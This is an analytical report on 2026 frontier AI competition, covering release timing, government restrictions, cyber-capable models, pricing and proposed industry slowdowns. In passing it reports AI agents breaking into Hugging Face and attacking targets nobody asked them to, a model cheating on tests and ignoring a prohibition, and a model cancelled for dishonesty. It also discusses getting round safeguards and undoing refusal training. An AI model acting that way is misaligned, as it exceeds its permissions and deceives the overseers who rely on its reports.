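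The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after 19 days. Anthropic also promised to expand officials' early access to future models and their safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the resulting arrangements as ad hoc, because the government's role before a release was still unsettled.

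The withdrawal also affects the measured gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 30 days after Fable 5 launched but eight days after it became available again. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for about 11 of those 30 days.

The government also influenced Sol's release date. Around the time Fable 5 returned, DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The general release therefore came at least a week or so after the request. Ordinary customers had to wait for both companies' models, although OpenAI was complying with a request and Anthropic with an order. Lawfare concluded that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system in practice.

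Google's part is less clear. While Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, the company said it was talking to the US government about its models. That is consistent with taking part in the voluntary process, but it does not establish whether the talks delayed any release. In early November the government was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

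### Rivals, products and investors

A rival's launch can lead a developer to release a model sooner. In the best-known example, OpenAI declared a "code red" over Gemini 3 Pro and released GPT-5.2 within 23 days of that model's launch. That is too little time to create a frontier model, so the pressure can only have affected how soon OpenAI finished and released a model it was already developing. Some safety policies also let a developer relax its requirements after a rival releases a similarly risky model.

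GPT-5.5 probably followed the same pattern. The Decoder reported in March, before Mythos Preview's restricted release, that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud". If Spud became GPT-5.5, as the timing suggests, Anthropic's announcement might have changed the release date by days or weeks, but it did not cause OpenAI to build the model.

Developers also like to launch a model together with products that use it. Google released Gemini 3 alongside a new coding tool and an agent that sorts email. According to *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025), Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu credited close cooperation between teams for having everything ready when the model was finished. A planned launch still has to wait if the model isn't ready, as when Google missed its June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

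Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview 12 days after its draft announcement leaked. The leak probably made little difference, because the leaked page already had a publication date and a plan to start with a small group of users.

Plans to sell shares are a more common explanation for release dates. The Decoder predicted in March that Anthropic and OpenAI would time the releases of their strongest models to suit their stock market debuts. Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public (Fortune, 2026), but this could be a coincidence. Anthropic released at least eight Opus or Fable models between 5 February and 9 November, or about one every 40 days. At that rate, a release would follow any given event within ten days about a quarter of the time.

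The share sale may have had more influence on how Anthropic dealt with the government. Fortune (2026) argued that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off the company's models again, could have endangered the sale. That gave Anthropic a financial reason to accept more government testing, even if this delayed its releases.

### Are close launches deliberate?

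Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google made Carbon generally available the next day. Developers release models so often that some launches will coincide by chance, even if the dates look coordinated or at least competitive.

Suppose a developer launches a model on a given date, and each of its two main rivals releases one at random every 42 days. A window of one day either side covers three days, so each rival has a 3 in 42 chance of launching within it. The chance that at least one does is

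1 − (1 − 3/42)² ≈ 14%

Developers usually avoid launching on weekends, which raises the figure because 42 days contain only 30 working days. For a launch on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − 3/30)², or 19%. The chance of a same-day match, like the one on 5 February, is about 7%.

The February match is less suspicious than even 7% suggests, because people notice launches that coincide and forget the rest. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model at random every 42 days, always on working days, there would be about two pairs of launches within a day of each other between January and November. In 2026 there were at least three. Besides the two above, GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Chance alone would produce three or more about one time in three.

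The release dates are therefore weak evidence that developers time their launches deliberately, though they do not rule it out. A developer with a finished model can easily move its launch by a day or two, and the change would be almost undetectable in the dates.

The circumstances of the November launches do not establish whether either company timed its release around the other's. Google had given Carbon to cyber defenders on 28 October, so it clearly did not build the model in response to Fable 5.2. It also gained little from launching a day after Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic had more to gain from going first, and it could have guessed that Carbon's general release was near, but there is no direct evidence that it chose its date for that reason.

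A example from September is more suggestive. On the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it and OpenAI issued press releases within a few hours of each other. OpenAI's announced that the still unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached its critical cyber level, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later. A press release is much easier to time than a model release, so OpenAI could have been competing for attention, but it also had an ordinary reason to explain Astra's risks before releasing it.

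### What release dates hide

A calendar lag based on release dates combines two things, the time a follower took to develop its model and the time each company held its model back:

measured lag = real lag + follower's holding time − leader's holding time

Suppose the leader has a new capability 60 days before its rival. The leader holds its model for 105 days before releasing it, and the rival holds its own for 30. The rival's model comes out on day 90 and the leader's on day 105, so the rival appears to be 15 days ahead.

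GPT-5.5 Pro matched Mythos Preview's estimated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It came out 16 days after Mythos Preview's restricted release, but 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version. The real lag was probably less than 58 days, since OpenAI's staff would also have had their model before the public did, and the early version of Mythos Preview was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

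Some models are never released. Two examples are GPT-6.1 Astra and a model OpenAI has not named, which played a key role when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model. Neither model appears in a record of public releases, though at least one was capable enough to cause serious trouble outside the company.

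Two mathematical results gave a rare view of the internal models that OpenAI and Anthropic had at about the same time. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). An internal OpenAI model had found it. Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

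The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to decide whether any combination of answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. The new algorithms are faster because the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If it grew like the square root of *n*, for example, going from 100 variables to 400 would double the exponent instead of quadrupling it.

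Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it could not have copied the published proof. In the autumn of 2026, both companies therefore had unreleased models that could solve the same famous problem. This is good evidence that they were close in at least one kind of mathematical research.

It is much weaker evidence that the models were equally capable, because the two companies may have needed very different numbers of attempts. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem within five attempts 97% of the time. A model with only a 5% chance would do almost as well, at 95%, if it had 60 attempts. The published proofs would not reveal this difference. Companies also choose which successes to announce, and the public sees few of their failures.

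The result doesn't show how far internal models were ahead of public ones either. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 24 days after its internal model found the algorithm, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after publishing its proof, so the internal models could have been early versions of the released ones. Researchers also posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (October 2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so an existing public model might have solved the problem with enough attempts. A proof in theoretical computer science is also a poor guide to how well a model would maintain a company's software for a week.

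## What changes for defenders and for buyers when several developers have similar models?

When only one developer has a model that can write working attacks on software, that developer decides who may use it. Once rivals have similar models, access depends on what each developer decides, and network defenders have less time to prepare. Buyers of coding agents benefit from the competition because they can compare prices and change suppliers.

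### The adaptation period

An adaptation period is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when society can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". She argues that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. Governments can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but containing a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is much harder because ever smaller developers will be able to offer it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

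*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner therefore recommends using the delay well instead of trying to make it permanent. Developers can lengthen it by holding back new abilities for a while, and better forecasts would let defenders start earlier. She accepts that the time may still be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking.

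### From Mythos Preview to public weights

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the idea because most of the dates are known. The table shows the time since the model's restricted release.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI puts GPT-5.5, a somewhat weaker hacker, on general release with safeguards | 16 |
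| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general release with classifiers | 63 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, the earliest plausible match from a rival | 93 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 143 |

Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

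GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model with a strong claim to match Mythos Preview at writing attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. A month earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fallen far short of that level. British and American government testers gave it 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and it never gained full control. The best American models gained full control on an average of 20, TechInformed reported.

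GLM-5.3 was probably still behind on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, so its success rate over all runs was at most 23%. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 29.2% of runs on the same benchmark or an earlier version of it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before its announcement was mid-April, just after Mythos Preview came out, so this estimate fits Anthropic's result. The adaptation period for writing attacks therefore lasted about 143 days, 40 fewer than the six-month minimum in Anthropic's forecast.

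The period ended at different times for different people. A skilled attacker who could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards had a fairly similar tool in April, while someone without that skill had to wait for the weights to be released.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, includes companies whose software much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), the two most serious grades. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

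Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Outside security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of them and agreed with that rating for 62.4%. If the rest are similar, about 3,870 of the flagged flaws would be high or critical.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had fixed 75 (14%). A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own software did better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

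The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Some of the secrecy is normal, because researchers customarily wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix comes out, so that users can update first. But the delay also meant that outsiders could not check the figure of 10,000 at the time.

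The 90 days for the 530 flaws already reported would have run out by 20 August, eight days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but not yet reported them. If it reported any of these after 30 May, attackers could download the model before the maintainers' 90 days ended.

A fix protects only those who install it, and it helps attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Faster updates are therefore as important as finding more flaws. Some equipment will never get updates, because its maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats what will never get fixed as one of the main uncertainties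 about the danger.

### Did Mythos Preview cause the rise in recorded flaws?

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities publicly disclosed by 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The flaws were already in the software, so the rise means that the organisations found more of them, not that their products became less safe.

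Higher spending may explain part of the rise. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme called Daybreak. If a model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of computing, a company that raises its monthly spending from $10,000 to $36,000 will find 36 flaws a month instead of 10, an increase of 260%, without any improvement in the model.

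Older and cheaper models could also find many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The security company Semgrep found that, with extra prompting, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence that the model mattered, but a fair comparison would need the same amount of computing for both searches.

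Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those advantages would still have helped in practice, because the maintainers spend so much of their time checking reports.

### Is one restriction worth much among several developers?

Restricting a model does less good once a rival sells a similar one. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview still had some use after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, because OpenAI added safeguards and Mythos Preview was still better at writing attacks. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, keeping Mythos Preview from the public could do little to stop attackers from getting that level of ability.

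Defenders are better off with several suppliers than with one. In April the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and allied countries sign up for less restricted versions of its models, Axios reported. A government office that Anthropic could not serve therefore had another possible supplier.

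The AI company Hugging Face had a more urgent need for a second supplier when OpenAI's agents broke into its computers. It wanted a model to examine the traces the intruders had left and work out what they had done, but safeguards on American models hindered this. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 logs, according to Fortune (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that an American ban on Chinese models would have removed this defence, although it accepted that such models could contain hidden backdoors.

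In another example, the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find holes in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations (Metz, *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*).

The two arguments are compatible because they apply at different times. Anthropic's restriction was useful while attackers had nothing similar, and it gave some of the most important software companies a head start of several months. Defenders outside the programme gained more from the competing models that followed. Once attackers have an alternative, continuing a restriction mainly keeps the better tool from defenders.

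### Safeguards are only as strong as the weakest

An attacker needs only one model that will help. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each one's safeguards. If the three chances are independent, an attacker who tries them all will succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ ≈ 27%

Protection is then weaker than one would expect from any single developer's safeguards. If one of the three developers blocks nothing, the attacker is certain to succeed, however much the other two spend on their classifiers.

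This applies only to models that can carry out attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them either, but it failed at the hardest part of each of the 41 browser tasks. GLM-5.3 was a bigger problem because it combined weak safeguards with ability close to Mythos Preview's. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that it refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests but failed against Claude's.

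Better training would not fully solve the problem for open-weight models. A developer that runs its own model can screen requests, ban users, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, and that users can often easily undo the training that made the model refuse requests. Z.ai's two-week delay, during which vetted security partners tested the model, therefore only postponed that loss. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have a lasting rule that organisations must register to use their most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted.

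Strong safeguards still limit misuse of abilities that only the leading models have. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular with somewhat different tests, compared with three of 13 for GLM-5.3. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, defenders have about four months to prepare after each new advance. They need a routine for this because the next advance arrives before those four months are over.

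### Price per token and cost per task

For buyers, having several similar models to choose from most visibly affects price. Developers charge per million tokens, with one rate for the text a model takes in and a higher one for the text it writes. Artificial Analysis also calculates each model's cost per task on its Intelligence Index. The table compares the three leading developers' models at the end of September 2026.

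| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, launch discount | $2 / $10 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, standard price | $4 / $20 | $3.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $5.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 |

Astra had the highest price per token, but Opus 5.5 cost the most per task because the models use different numbers of tokens. Argon generated about 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000, so at launch prices their output cost $0.62 and $1.35 respectively. Astra's output cost only about twice as much, even though each output token was five times as expensive. The rest of the bill is mostly for input, which builds up because an agent sends its growing record of the job back to the model at each step. Developers give large discounts on input they have stored from an earlier step, and these discounts also vary.

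Opus 5.5's token rates were 40% of Astra's, but it cost 83% more per task. If both models had the same mix of tokens and the same discounts, Opus 5.5 used about 4.6 times as many tokens. It also scored five points higher than Astra on the index. Buyers who could accept a score one point below Astra's had a much cheaper choice in GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost about $0.74 per task.

All three developers have released stronger models since then. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory price until 30 November and planned to double the price after that. The table gives Carbon's price starting in December, and the other prices come from Franzen's comparison of 10 November.

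| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 |
| Grok 4.7 (shorter prompts) | $2 / $6 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 / $4.40 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 / $4.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |

Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, so Anthropic cut the price of its top public model by a fifth in five months while making it better. Competition is a likely reason, though the newer model may also be cheaper to run.

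Among the cheapest models, a low price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost per task. Solar Mini 4, from the Korean developer Upstage, costs about five times as much per task as GPT-6 Luna, although the two have similar prices per token. But cheap models can save buyers money on tasks well within their ability. UK AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time.

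Franzen notes that buyers should also count retries and human corrections. If someone checks every attempt and the agent starts again after each failure, the average cost is

cost per finished job = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

Suppose a cheap model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $6 and succeeds 80% of the time. Before counting the time spent checking the work, a finished job costs an average of $4 with the cheap model and $7.50 with the expensive one. If a programmer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the expensive model costs less per finished job, at $32.50 compared with $44.

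### Switching between models

Connecting a program to another developer's model may take only a few changed lines. Most of the work of switching comes afterwards. A team has to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, check the new one on its own code, review what the agent may access and learn how it tends to fail. The team may also need a new harness.

Suppose a team spends $10,000 a month on a coding agent and could save 40% by using a rival's, but switching takes $15,000 worth of engineers' time. The team will need almost four months to recover that cost. The median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has lasted seven weeks, so the top model will typically have changed twice by then. Switching to every new leader is therefore a poor policy for such a team, though a large and lasting saving can justify a move.

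Tools that run several developers' models, such as GitHub Copilot and Grok Build, make switching easier because the programmer keeps the same harness. But the customer depends on the tool's owner and its agreements with developers. Grok Build users nearly lost OpenAI's models in November, when OpenAI and Grok Build's owner had a dispute.

A second model also gives buyers a fallback if they lose access to the first. In June, a US government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Open-weight models are the safest backup against such a withdrawal, because no developer can change or withdraw a copy that a company runs itself. Mint reports that companies including Microsoft have considered offering Chinese models on their platforms, mainly to control costs.

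### Shared faults

A second model adds less protection than a buyer might expect if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a company has a second model review the first one's code, and each model misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If half of each model's misses are faults that neither can detect, more than 5% get past both.

Models from different developers may share weaknesses because they learn from much of the same public code, and some developers train on other models' outputs. Irregular found one such weakness when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. All of these models may therefore be worse at finding flaws in a company's private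 code than tests on familiar public code suggest.

GLM-5.3 kept using remembered code in a test that explicitly prohibited it. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model obeys such limits before giving it more access. This check is especially important for buyers who choose a replacement mainly on price.

There is also evidence that different models can make up for one another's weaknesses. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker on its own than Z.ai's GLM-5.1, but it approached the tasks differently, so the two achieved more together than either did alone. The best second model may therefore be one that fails on different tasks, even if its average score is lower. A buyer can check this by running both models on the same past jobs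 and counting the faults that neither catches.

Models from different suppliers can run on the same equipment as well as miss the same problems. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, so a company that keeps Gemini as a backup for Claude could lose access to both if a single data centre failed.

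## Does a close race discourage caution, and can developers slow down together?

Buyers gain when developers follow one another closely, but each developer then has a reason to skimp on safety, because a rival may take first place during a month spent on testing. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. Both companies delayed some of their work, but neither can yet be sure that its rivals will do the same.

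### The race as a game

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

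capability − safety level

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is how much the team dislikes losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose e is 0.5, everyone can see everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win with a level just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team cuts its precautions and wins. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.2. The second team would then have to go below 0.1 to win, which is worth no more to it than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets by losing. In general,

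leader's safety level = the smaller of 1 and lead ÷ e

With e still at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more can take every precaution.

Dislike of the rival matters as much as the size of the lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if e, the measure of dislike, is 0.25, but only 0.2 if e is 1. The formula therefore predicts more corner-cutting between hostile countries than between two American companies separated by the same lead, especially if those companies sell each other's models.

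The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and, surprisingly, with better information. The table gives the leader's average safety level when e is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 58% |
| 5 | 40% | 33% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams do harm because they are likely to narrow the gap between the top two. The average lead falls from 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five. When capabilities are secret, each of five teams is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter. Information is dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its position has to choose a level of precaution that suits the average case.

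### How well the assumptions fit

The game ends when one player wins, whereas the lead among AI developers has changed at least 19 times on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4, and the median lead lasted seven weeks. A developer that loses first place usually gets another chance soon, so a delay loses it some sales and prestige but does not put it out of the race. Developers therefore give up much less by being cautious than players in the game do.

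The assumption that the race has a single winner would become more realistic if a developer's AI sped up its research so much that rivals could never catch up. Some powerful people already believe it. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This belief can discourage caution even if it is wrong.

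The game also leaves out governments. Since June 2026, American officials have delayed or restricted several releases, so a developer that skips a test can't count on reaching customers first.

Precautions can also improve the product. The dishonesty that helped lead OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra would have made it a worse coding agent. Customers punish some kinds of carelessness even without regulators, but they have much less reason to punish a developer whose model helps strangers attack someone else's network.

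### Safety policies that mention rivals

Both leading developers account for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

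The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

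These clauses are close to what the game predicts, since they make one company's precautions depend on another's. They are also defensible, because withholding a dangerous ability may protect nobody if it is already on sale elsewhere. But each developer decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Developers' conduct in 2026 was better than the clauses would suggest. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require this. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout, so its researchers could still benefit from Mythos while the company gave up sales.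 The high cost of running the model also contributed to the delay.

Delays to training are a better test, because they slow the next model as well as the current one. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November.

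Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead. The frontier usually gains about 15 points a year on the Epoch index, or 1.7 points in six weeks, which is slightly less than the median step from one leader to the next. A developer that cared only about staying in front would not give that up. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, since it followed break-ins by the company's agents and officials were watching closely at the time.

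### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's position changed quickly during the year. In June it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dropped that condition for part of the plan. Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

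He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

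Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study deception, cheating and hacking in real systems. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Romero reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy a company's good practices as well as its products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that recruitment drives much of the effect. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading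 company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of 14 days and exempted work on safety and security.

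If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 14-day wait would leave researchers using a model with a time horizon about 9% shorter than the newest model's. With the 90-day wait, it would be about 44% shorter. Even the longer wait would slow research only to the extent that the research depends on having the newest model.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring them

OpenAI's plan would limit the models' ability directly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a level of ability they would not pass until they could understand and monitor their models better. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, broadened the idea on 30 November. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and society could relax those limits as safety methods improve. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter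 a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In practice developers use its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives GPT-3.5 a score of about 0.99 and GPT-4 a score of about 0.91, where lower is better. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 typically gave it 40%. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of company code that it keeps out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

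Small changes in the score can go with large changes in ability. After OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, its AI began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants a limit based on a general measure mainly because of this uncertainty, since nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of.

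On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures supporting this objection. The ability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

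| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical perplexity but ability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

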